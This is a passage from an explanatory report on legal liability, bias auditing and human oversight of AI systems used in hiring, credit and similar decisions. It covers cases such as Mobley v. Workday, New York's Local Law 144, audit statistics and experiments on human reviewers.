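In practice, too little liability may be a bigger problem for injured people than too much is for companies. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil's summary of a longer article, points out that a plaintiff must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and that "don't release the system" does not count under current law. Weil would therefore apply strict liability to some AI harms. Identifying a precaution seems a larger obstacle than duty, which Abungu considers the main one. Even in Arizona, the patient's family would have to show what the developer should have done differently, and most of the evidence would be in the developer's files.

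Other proposals try to make that proof easier:

- Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would borrow the malfunction doctrine from product liability law. It lets a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed, without identifying the defect.
- *Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* would base liability on the reason for the failure, which would require developers to keep good records of how they built the system.
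- Herbosch would adapt a rule from medical cases that compensates people for a lost chance. If proper testing would have given the heart patient a 40% chance of surviving, the family would receive 40% of the full damages.

### Unequal effects without intent or foresight

Negligence law offers little to a rejected job applicant, because courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses. Discrimination law covers such losses, and an applicant who claims disparate impact does not have to prove that the employer intended or foresaw the unequal effect.

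The applicant first shows that a particular practice, such as using a scoring tool, disadvantages a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if the employer does so, the applicant can still win by proving that the employer refused an equally good alternative that would have disadvantaged the group less. If the hypothetical hiring tool invites men more often than women, the employer would have to defend it even if nobody had foreseen the disparity.

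Foresight alone doesn't prove intent. In 1979, the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that favoured veterans for state jobs, although legislators must have known that nearly all veterans were men. The court held that discriminatory intent means acting because of the effect on women, not merely in spite of it. Intent affects what victims can recover under the main federal law on job discrimination. Only intentional discrimination can lead to punitive damages, while a disparate impact claim, which is based on a practice's unequal effects, mostly brings lost pay and an order to change the practice.

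Rane writes that a hiring tool might also reject student athletes, redheads or people from a certain postcode, and that the law protects none of these groups. Redheads probably have no claim, but if a postcode acts as a proxy for race, applicants can bring a disparate impact claim based on race.

The most important test of these rules for AI is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions.

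In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the disparate impact claims proceed. She reasoned that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, they had handed the job of rejecting applicants to its software. She dismissed the intentional discrimination claims because Mobley had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant to discriminate. In May 2025, she let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide aged 40 or over, and in July she extended it to people scored by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. The group could be very large, because Workday had told the court that employers used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

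Those preliminary rulings let people join the case but did not decide whether the software disadvantages older applicants. Workday can ask the judge to break up the group after both sides have gathered evidence. Two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have held that the age discrimination law allows disparate impact claims by employees but not by applicants.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, supported Mobley in a 2024 court filing. The federal government has since turned against disparate impact claims. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give them low priority, and in September the EEOC moved to close the ones it was still investigating. In December, the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

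None of this repealed the laws Congress passed, so applicants can still sue, but they must now do so without help from an agency that can demand an employer's records. Losing that help matters more in disparate impact claims than in most others, because one rejection letter contains no evidence of a gap between groups. Bias audits, where the law requires them, may supply some of the figures applicants need.

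### Foreseeable misuse under the EU AI Act

Negligence and discrimination claims usually follow an injury or a rejection. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect, providers of these systems will have to consider foreseeable harm before anyone suffers it, both from the system's intended use and from its "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Such misuse is any use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or predictable interaction with other systems, even if the user means no harm.

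A vendor that designs a hiring tool to help recruiters sort applications for warehouse jobs should expect that some recruiters will use it to rank nurses. It should also expect that busy recruiters will reject everybody below a certain score without opening their files, and that an employer will connect the tool to a program that sends rejection letters automatically.

Article 9 requires the provider to assess such risks and keep the assessment up to date for as long as the system is in use. The provider must remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those it cannot remove, and give users the information they need. For example, the vendor could block job types it has never tested. The provider's instructions must warn of foreseeable misuse that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and the human oversight the Act requires must address these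 risks too.

The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, and the Act's introductory text says that providers need not retrain a system just to deal with misuse.

A regulator can enforce these duties even if nobody has been hurt, but a breach doesn't automatically entitle a victim to compensation. Herbosch notes that the EU considered but did not adopt a rule that would have presumed a causal link once a victim had proved fault and harm.

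Deciding how precisely to describe a harm is also a problem under the Act. A description like "recruiters may rely on the tool too much" is broad enough to blame a vendor afterwards, but too vague to help the vendor design a safeguard. With a more specific description, such as "a recruiter rejects 200 people in one click", the vendor can see that it needs to change the button.

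## How audits examine a system's behaviour

An audit systematically compares many decisions, which is usually necessary to find a discriminatory failure. Vendors, researchers, regulators and ordinary users all carry out audits, and they follow much the same steps.

### From a question to a retest

An audit of the hypothetical hiring tool might go like this:

1. Choose a question. "Is the tool fair?" is too vague, but "Does the tool invite women to interview for warehouse jobs as often as equally qualified men?" has an answer.
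2. Obtain access. The employer might hand over every application and score from the past year, or the auditor might only be able to apply for jobs like anybody else.
3. Sample real applications or build artificial ones.
4. Compare the outcomes for each group, and work out how often chance alone would produce a gap that large.
5. Report the results, along with the dates, the version of the tool, and how many applications the auditor left out and why.
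6. Test again after the vendor changes the tool, using new cases.

In the third step, the auditor chooses between real applications and invented ones. Men and women who actually apply will differ in experience, so a gap in invitations may reflect that difference rather than discrimination. Invented applications can be identical except for the applicant's gender, but the results may not hold for real applicants.

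Vendors update their tools often, and Gao and colleagues found in paired CV tests that an update can change the direction of a bias. An audit of one version is therefore weak evidence about the next.

### Who can see what

| Auditor | What the auditor can usually see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Maker or operator | Everything, including training data | Amsterdam's tests of its welfare model |
| Outsiders with access | Records the organisation shares | The study of the American hospital software |
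| Outsiders without access | What any customer or applicant sees | Paired CV tests of language models |
| Ordinary users | Their own results and what others post | Twitter users' tests of picture cropping |

A system's makers can examine it most fully and fix what they find, but they can also keep the results to themselves. Outsiders can publish freely, but without access to the system they often don't know which threshold an employer uses or who really applies.

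Outsiders with access to a system can sometimes learn things that its customers cannot. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2026) studied one vendor's recommendations to 156 employers. Each employer sees only its own applicants, so none could have found out whether the same people were being rejected everywhere.

Users have the least access to a system, but there are many of them. In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic cropping seemed to keep white faces in view more often than Black ones. They posted tall pictures with one face at each end, then swapped the faces to check that position wasn't the cause. Twitter ran its own tests, found a small average bias towards white faces, and largely stopped cropping pictures automatically. The users had found a real problem, but examples like theirs can't be used to measure how large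 a problem is, because people choose to share the striking ones.

Even an auditor with full access to a system may lack the data needed to detect discrimination, such as applicants' ethnicity. Keita's *Refining Regulation, Policy and Governance for More Effective Mitigation of Intersectional Discrimination* reports a 2025 discussion of this problem among European equality experts. EU data protection law restricts the use of such data, and job applicants are hardly free to refuse consent. The AI Act makes some exceptions for correcting bias, but these mainly cover testing a system rather than monitoring it in use.

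FINDHR, a research project on discrimination in AI-assisted hiring, proposes using multi-party computation, which lets organisations calculate a joint result without seeing one another's data. In a simple version, three employers want to know how many disabled applicants they rejected in total. Each splits its number into three random pieces that add up to it, keeps one piece and sends one to each of the others. Each then announces the sum of the pieces it holds. These three sums add up to the total, but no employer learns another's number.

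### Two applications that differ only in the name

Economists developed the paired test to study human recruiters. The best-known example, published by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan in 2004, used invented CVs with distinctively Black or white names. According to *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), later research confirmed that the pattern they found persists across the labour market.

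To test the hiring tool, an auditor might write 2,000 different CVs and submit each one twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. The results might look like this:

| | Man invited | Man rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Woman invited** | 500 pairs | 45 pairs |
| **Woman rejected** | 75 pairs | 1,380 pairs |

The tool invited 575 men (28.75%) and 545 women (27.25%). In 1,880 pairs it treated both the same, so those pairs don't show which sex it favours. If it favoured neither, the other 120 pairs should split like coin tosses, about 60 each way. Instead, the man was invited in 75 and the woman in 45. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so the auditor can be fairly sure that the name matters.

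The auditor could instead have sent 2,000 men's CVs and 2,000 unrelated women's CVs. If the tool had again invited 575 men and 545 women, chance would produce a gap that large about 29% of the time, because one set of CVs might be slightly better than the other. Pairing removes that possibility, so it can detect much smaller gaps.

Small mistakes can ruin the test. A name may suggest a person's age or class as well as their sex, so the auditor should use many names. The auditor should also randomise the order of submission, since the tool might reject the second copy as a duplicate. If a language model writes the second version of each CV, the auditor should check that only the name changed. Swapping the names with ordinary software is safer.

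The larger problem is that a paired test measures only the effect of the detail the auditor changes. If a hiring tool marks people down for career gaps, and more women than men have them, it could treat both applications in every pair the same and still invite 30% of real male applicants and 18% of real female applicants to interview. An auditor needs real applications to find this difference.

### How many cases are enough

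Before comparing two groups of real applicants, the auditor should work out how many people the comparison needs. By convention, auditors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap, and want an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists. The second figure is called the test's power. If the two selection rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, then:

people needed per group ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

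The 7.85 comes from the two conventions. For rates of 10% and 8%, the sum is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.0004, or about 3,200 people per group. Other rates give very different answers:

| Selection rates | Selection-rate ratio | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 18% | 0.60 | 195 |
| 50% and 40% | 0.80 | 385 |
| 10% and 8% | 0.80 | 3,210 |
| 2% and 1.6% | 0.80 | 17,340 |

The last three rows have the same ratio, but the last one needs 45 times as many people as the second. Discrimination is therefore hardest to detect in the most competitive jobs, where the tool rejects nearly everyone.

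An auditor with too few cases will usually miss a real gap between groups. With 300 people per group and true rates of 10% and 8%, the test would miss the gap about 86% of the time. A finding of "no significant difference" may mean that the tool is fair or that the audit was too small, and readers cannot tell which unless the report gives the numbers.

A gap is much harder to detect when the group is small. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, the auditor needs about 1,480 of its members to detect the same gap, even with plenty of data on everyone else. That requires about 74,000 applicants in total, more than most employers will ever have for one kind of job.

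Groups defined by several traits at once are smaller still. Suppose that 12% of an employer's 10,000 applicants are Black, half are women and a tenth are over 60, and that these traits are unrelated. Only 60 applicants are then Black women over 60. The tool would select six of them at a selection rate of 10%, and about five at 8%. A difference of about one person is too small for any statistical method to reliably distinguish the two rates.

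Checking more groups also produces more false alarms. If an auditor compares 13 groups with a fourteenth, and each comparison has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 49%. Auditors can apply a stricter standard to each comparison, but then they need data on even more people. For small groups, it is usually better to combine several years of data or to use paired tests, for which an auditor can write as many CVs as the budget allows.

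### Gender Shades and what companies did next

Gender Shades (2018), the best-known outside audit of AI, needed no special access. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that classified faces as male or female. Existing collections of test photographs contained mostly lighter-skinned people, so the two researchers assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They labelled each photograph by sex and skin type and ran them all through products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii.

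Overall, the products were right 88% to 94% of the time, but nearly all the worst errors were on darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2018 and published the results in 2019, adding two companies that the first audit had not named:

| Company | Errors on lighter-skinned men, first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, retest |
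|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | Not tested | 22.5% |

By the time of the retest, all three named companies had released new versions that made far fewer errors. The two unnamed companies did about as badly as the named ones had at first. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* cites both studies as evidence that outside audits change what vendors do.

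That is probably right, but the comparison has two weaknesses. The first round did not include Amazon and Kairos, so they may also have improved, from an even worse start. The companies also had access to the photographs and could have adjusted their software to do well on them.

Amazon disputed the retest, arguing in part that guessing a person's sex is a different task from recognising a face. In June 2020 it suspended police use of its face recognition, IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition, and Microsoft said it would not sell such software to American police until a federal law governed its use. These decisions came during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, so the audits only partly explain them.

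### What users notice together

Buolamwini and Gebru knew which problem they were looking for, but users sometimes find problems that no expert thought to test for, because they know things about their own lives that the developers don't. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a website to make auditing by users more systematic, and tested it with 45 university students auditing the image generator Stable Diffusion.

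The site displays the pictures from two prompts side by side, so a person can see a discriminatory failure on one screen. A student from Pakistan thought the pictures of "Pakistani people" looked fine until comparing them with those of "Indian people", which were of much better quality. The student reported this as unfair. Students submitted 164 reports, 74% of which compared different prompts.

Students used a form to report what they had seen, why it might be harmful and to whom, and what a better result would look like. Ten people who evaluate generative AI for a living then looked at the results and found the reports useful, especially the explanations of who might be hurt, although dozens were hard to interpret.

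The site also offered examples from earlier expert audits. Students who looked at more of them reported more problems per prompt, but they often submitted close variations on what they had just read. Race and gender accounted for 69% of the labels students gave to affected groups, even though the site showed which topics others had neglected. Students at one American university are a poor sample of the people an image generator might offend. Deng and colleagues chose them to avoid burdening marginalised people with an untested system.

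To separate real problems from noise, 84 online workers checked the reports. On average, about 80% of those who checked a report said they understood why its author found the pictures harmful. But in a few cases, most of the checkers didn't understand a harm that was clear to every member of the research team. The researchers suspect that the people who wrote these reports belonged to groups with few members among the checkers. A company that acted only on reports most people agreed with would discard some important ones.

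### New York's experiment with compulsory audits

Most audits are voluntary, but New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires them for certain automated tools used in hiring or promotion. Since July 2023, employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

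The auditor has to calculate the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The auditor then divides each rate by that of the most selected group to get the selection-rate ratio, which the law calls the impact ratio. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.2 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might well be breaking others. The law also doesn't require audits to cover age or disability, so an audit need not examine the kind of age discrimination that applicants have alleged against Workday.

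If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss disparities among the top scorers. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, but the employer interviews only the top 100, who are 80 men and 20 women. The published ratio would be 1.0, while the ratio for interviews would be 0.25.

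Few employers published audit results. Soon after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black found results from only five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). By November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues had found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, from 31 organisations (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). They found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, nearly all of which use software to manage job applications.

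The rest did not necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than anything else, or lets it overrule human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool is covered, so an outsider who finds no audit on a company's website cannot tell whether the company is ignoring the law or doesn't need an audit.

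In 83% of the published audits, the auditor left out some applicants because their race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the results. Suppose a tool selected 40 of the 100 applicants known to belong to one group, and 50% of applicants in the most selected group. The published ratio of the two rates would be 0.8. If another 50 applicants of unknown race all belonged to the first group, its true rate could be anywhere from 40 out of 150 to 90 out of 150, depending on how many of them were selected, and the ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2.

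If the people whose group was unknown all belonged to one group, 70% of the ratios the researchers checked could really have been below 0.8. They admit that this assumption is extreme, since it is unlikely to be true. When they assumed instead that these people resembled those whose group was known, the share fell to 28%. Even with the reported ratios taken at face value, 53% of the audits included at least one below 0.8.

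Some audits contained almost no information about the tool. The law lets auditors use test data when there aren't enough real applicants, and 16% of the reports did so. At least one of these used scores from a random number generator. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and they often left out Native Hawaiians, other Pacific Islanders and Native Americans. The smallest groups may therefore go unchecked every year, although there is a good statistical reason not to judge a tool on six people.

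### How pooling can hide discrimination

The law also lets auditors combine data from several employers and kinds of job. Imagine an audit that combines warehouse jobs with finance jobs:

| | Black applicants invited | White applicants invited | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 600 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 1.20 |
| Finance jobs | 200 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 0.67 |
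| Combined | 800 of 2,000 | 800 of 2,000 | 1.00 |

*Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a study of 156 employers that covered 4 million applications for 1,700 positions. According to Sarah Bana, who worked on the study with Bommasani, the pattern was roughly that the combined figures looked perfectly balanced, but a Black applicant for a finance job was a third less likely to get an interview.

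Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately and found an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.62% of positions. About 26% of applications from Black applicants went to those positions. If the tool had selected Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most favoured group, about 40,000 more applications would have gone forward.

Splitting the data leaves fewer people in each comparison, so chance affects the results more. If a tool gives members of two groups the same 30% chance of selection, but only 50 people from each group apply, the ratio for a given group will fall below 0.8 by chance more than one time in five. Auditors should report both the combined and the separate figures, with the number of applicants beside each.

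### What the comptroller found

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the state comptroller, whose office checks how public bodies perform, called that enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department relied on complaints, but that 75% of the test calls the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

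The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible breaches among the same companies. The department had not followed its own written procedure or consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped.

It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. But it refused to look for offenders before receiving complaints, or to find out why it received so few. An applicant may not know that a tool was used, and so would have no reason to complain. Timko and Schmidt expect enforcement to improve, but their firm sells these audits and would benefit if it did.

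The department has since become more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes its bigger budget, new data analysis division and new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm says algorithmic decisions are among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

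More enforcement staff should lead to more published audits, since fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. But enforcement will not fix the flaw in what the law requires auditors to measure. An employer with a median-based ratio of 1.0 would still comply even if it had a severe gap in interviews.

### Language models as auditors

Auditing by hand is slow, yet *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* observes that researchers build nearly all third-party audits this way and run them only once. A language model can write thousands of test cases in an afternoon, run them again after every update, and grade the answers.

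In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) tested a way of dividing audit work between AI agents and people. They tested it on a chatbot that recommends products to shoppers. One agent suggested things to try, a second flagged possible failures in the chatbot's answers, and a third drafted a report. A person chose what to test, decided what counted as a failure and submitted the report. A fourth agent then combined the reports for the company's specialists.

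Seventy-one people did audits both with and without this help. With the help, on average 14.2% of their attempts made the assistant fail, compared with 4.0% without it, and they tried a wider range of approaches. But some people followed the suggestions instead of their own ideas, and many accepted the agents' verdicts and draft reports with few changes. A person who approves whatever the agent flags adds little judgement, even if the company records the audit as human.

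Auditing requires judgement because the same answer can be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in another. Recommending peanut snacks is fine unless the shopper mentioned an allergic child three messages earlier. Park and colleagues note that language models are still unreliable at judging harm in context, and that fully automated audits can share the blind spots of the systems they test. Different models sometimes fail the same easy question, as they did in Humanity's First Exam, so one model may mark another's wrong answer as right.

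Even a good automatic grader can give a misleading failure rate. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 100 are bad. The grader catches 90 of the bad ones but also wrongly flags 198 (2%) of the 9,900 good ones. It flags 288 answers in total, so the chatbot appears to fail almost three times as often as it does, and more than two thirds of the flags are false alarms.

If people have measured how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, the auditor can correct the figure:

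true failure rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Here that is (2.88% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%), or 1%, the correct rate. The false alarm rate is easy to measure, because a person can reread a few hundred flagged answers and count how many are fine. The catch rate is harder to measure, because the ten bad answers the grader missed are among the 9,712 it passed, and someone who read a thousand of those would expect to find only one. Planting known bad answers among the rest would be quicker, provided they resemble the ones the chatbot gives.

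Four specialists in responsible AI reviewed the results from Park and colleagues. They wanted to know which areas the audit had covered and whether they could try to reproduce a failure after fixing it. They also wanted evaluations of the auditing agents, which are AI systems that can fail too. Their failures are harder to notice because people use their output to judge another system.

### Why a passed audit may mean little

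Critics often complain that auditors measure what is easy to count. An audit of one tool's selection rates doesn't check whether the tool picks people who can do the job, and it ignores the stages before and after the tool is used. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) instead follows candidates through several stages of recruitment at a public employment agency. If one group's selection rate is 0.9 times another's at each of three stages, every stage passes the usual 80% test, but the overall ratio is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73, which fails it. Some people lose out before they apply. Earlier research that *Applied and Filtered* cites found that women saw fewer online adverts for high-paying jobs.

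This is a good reason to take other measurements alongside ratios. A ratio of 0.5 is still worth knowing about, and the other measurements need much of the same data.

Critics also complain that companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that declared whether tools had "passed", even where it lacked demographic data on most applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Readers cannot tell whether employers fixed or hid any failures.

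Accountants face the same conflict of interest, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a way to reduce it among pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to assign auditors to factories at random, pay them from a central fund, and check some of their readings. The auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Nobody has tried these changes with AI audits on a similar scale, but nothing about hiring software seems to rule them out.

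Companies can also tune a system to the test. The firms in Gender Shades, for example, could have improved their software only on photographs like those of the parliamentarians. Gerchick and colleagues mention a related trick called "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks whichever data makes the tool look best. Auditors can prevent most of this by keeping the test cases secret, replacing them for each retest, and announcing in advance which months of data they will use. Tuning isn't cheating if the test cases closely resemble real ones, because a system that gets better at the test will then also get better at its job.

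The most serious criticism of audits is that often nothing happens afterwards. New York's law requires the figures to be published but doesn't require any improvement. Applicants could use the figures in a disparate impact claim, but without the federal help they once had. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, criticises the withdrawal of that help in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Keita reports that few people in Europe make formal complaints about algorithms, partly because they don't know what happened to them and partly because complaining seems more trouble than it is worth.

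Some audits lead to changes. After Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the American hospital software, they contacted its maker, which confirmed the problem on its own data from millions of patients. The two teams then built an experimental version that predicted health as well as cost, and it reduced the bias by 84%. The researchers had found the cause as well as the gap, so the company knew what to change, which it could not have learned from the ratios that New York requires.

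## How well people catch errors in individual decisions

Unlike an audit, human review deals with one decision at a time and can stop a mistake before it affects anyone. For example, a recruiter might open the file of an applicant marked for rejection by a hiring tool and override the tool by inviting her to an interview. European law relies heavily on this safeguard.

### What European law requires

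Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal effects or affect them in a similarly serious way, such as a loan refusal. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but that person can still ask for a human to step in.

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) notes that scholars dispute how well the article works. An employer could get around it by having someone approve every rejection without reviewing it. The EU's highest court partly closed this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa. It held that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

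The AI Act also requires companies that make high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. This oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The design must help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

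*Article 14* sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate can waive it for the police and for migration, border and asylum authorities.

None of these AI Act duties apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education, credit and policing. The duties for systems built into products such as medical devices now start on 2 August 2028. Neither law sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

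### What a reviewer needs

To catch an error, a reviewer needs information, time, skill, authority and a reason to object.

Reviewers often lack basic information about how reliable a system is. Prison officials in Catalonia use software called RisCanvi to assess how likely inmates are to reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the inmates it classes as high-risk go on to reoffend. The officials probably don't know the 18% figure, because the software doesn't display it. Rarely disagreeing doesn't prove that they are careless, since the software may be right about most of the inmates it classes as low-risk.

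People may have little time to catch an error. A recruiter who has to check 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 alerted its driver 0.2 seconds before the collision, according to The Parliament Magazine. A car travelling at 40 mph covers less than four metres in that time.

Skill at catching errors means knowing both the subject and the ways the system tends to fail. A good recruiter, for example, may not realise that a tool misreads career gaps.

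A reviewer can formally have the authority to reject a system's recommendation but lack it in practice, for instance if accepting takes one click and rejecting takes a form and a supervisor's signature. She also needs a reason to go to that trouble, because she has to explain herself if she overrides the system and turns out to be wrong, but can blame the system if she agreed with it.

### How review can add errors

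Signal detection theory helps explain how well a reviewer can tell wrong recommendations from right ones. Wrong recommendations usually make her more suspicious, but some look fine, and some right ones look odd. She objects when her suspicion passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also overturns more right decisions.

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer catches 70% of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturns 5% of the 9,900 right ones:

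| | Wrong decisions missed | Right decisions overturned | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Catches 70%, overturns 5% | 30 | 495 | 525 |
| Catches 70%, overturns 0.5% | 30 | About 50 | About 80 |

The reviewer in the second row raises the number of errors more than fivefold, even though she sounds competent. Only 70 of her 565 overrides are correct. If she overturned only 0.5% of the correct decisions, her review would reduce errors by about a fifth.

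In general, review reduces the number of errors only if:

share of wrong decisions caught ÷ share of right decisions overturned > right decisions ÷ wrong decisions

Here the right side is 99. The left side is 14 for the reviewer who overturns 5% of the correct decisions and 140 for the one who overturns 0.5%.

The first reviewer could not match the second just by objecting less often. In the standard version of the theory, where suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, she could cut her mistaken overrides to 0.5% by becoming more cautious, but she would then catch only about 34% of the wrong decisions. That would leave about 115 errors, still more than with no review. Her best option would be to object only when she is almost certain, which would leave about 92 errors. To do much better, she would need better information about each case.

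Review is more useful when the system makes more errors. If 2,000 of the 10,000 decisions were wrong, the same reviewer would miss 600 of them and overturn 400 correct decisions, cutting errors from 2,000 to 1,000.

These totals count every error equally, but some errors are often worse than others. If an override only sends a case to a second person, 495 mistaken overrides waste some time, while each wrong decision the reviewer catches might have jailed an innocent person. An organisation can accept many false alarms if they do little harm and the errors it wants to catch are terrible.

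### Why people miss rare errors more often

The example also overstates the share of errors a reviewer would catch, because people catch a smaller share when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered pictures for a tool, much as airport staff search bags for weapons. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

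One reason reviewers miss errors is that they learn to expect correct recommendations. After 99 correct ones, a vague suspicion about the next is probably a false alarm, so ignoring it is reasonable. Reviewers also get little practice at recognising errors, and their attention fades. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that checking every decision turns into rubber-stamping as volume grows, while stepping in only for exceptions depends on vigilance, which declines over time.

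People can be worse at reviewing a system's decisions when the system is better. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) cite earlier research in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better. The researcher who ran that study called this "falling asleep at the wheel".

### Professionals who followed fair and unfair advice equally

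The European Commission's research centre tested whether reviewers stop an AI system from discriminating. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the three-stage experiment.

First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes to simulate doing a job. They also received a small loan that tripled in value and chose how much to pay back, to simulate repaying a bank.

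The researchers then trained two kinds of AI model to predict who would do well. The "fair" kind used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" kind also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The generic kind was right about 91% of the time and the fair kind 84.5%, but the researchers did not test either on new applicants.

Finally, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Of these, 460 had no AI advice, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 from a generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the advice might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended partly on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

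Participants followed the fair and the discriminatory advice equally, but didn't follow either very much. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice they were given, whether it was fair or discriminatory.

But the advice still affected their decisions. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men. Fair advice removed this preference, and discriminatory advice reversed it. Discriminatory advice also led them to discriminate against Italians, while fair advice did not reduce bias by nationality. The professionals ignored much of the useful information in the advice but did not filter out the bias.

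Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine even when it does better than they do. They also say that the professionals followed the discriminatory AI more when its advice matched their preferences, which would be selective adherence. But their analysis found that personal preferences affected choices about equally whether the advice was fair, discriminatory or absent, so this experiment is weak evidence for selective adherence. Agudo and colleagues cite clearer evidence from an American experiment, in which people gave more weight to an algorithm when it rated Black defendants as high-risk or white defendants as low-risk.

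### People who copied a biased machine

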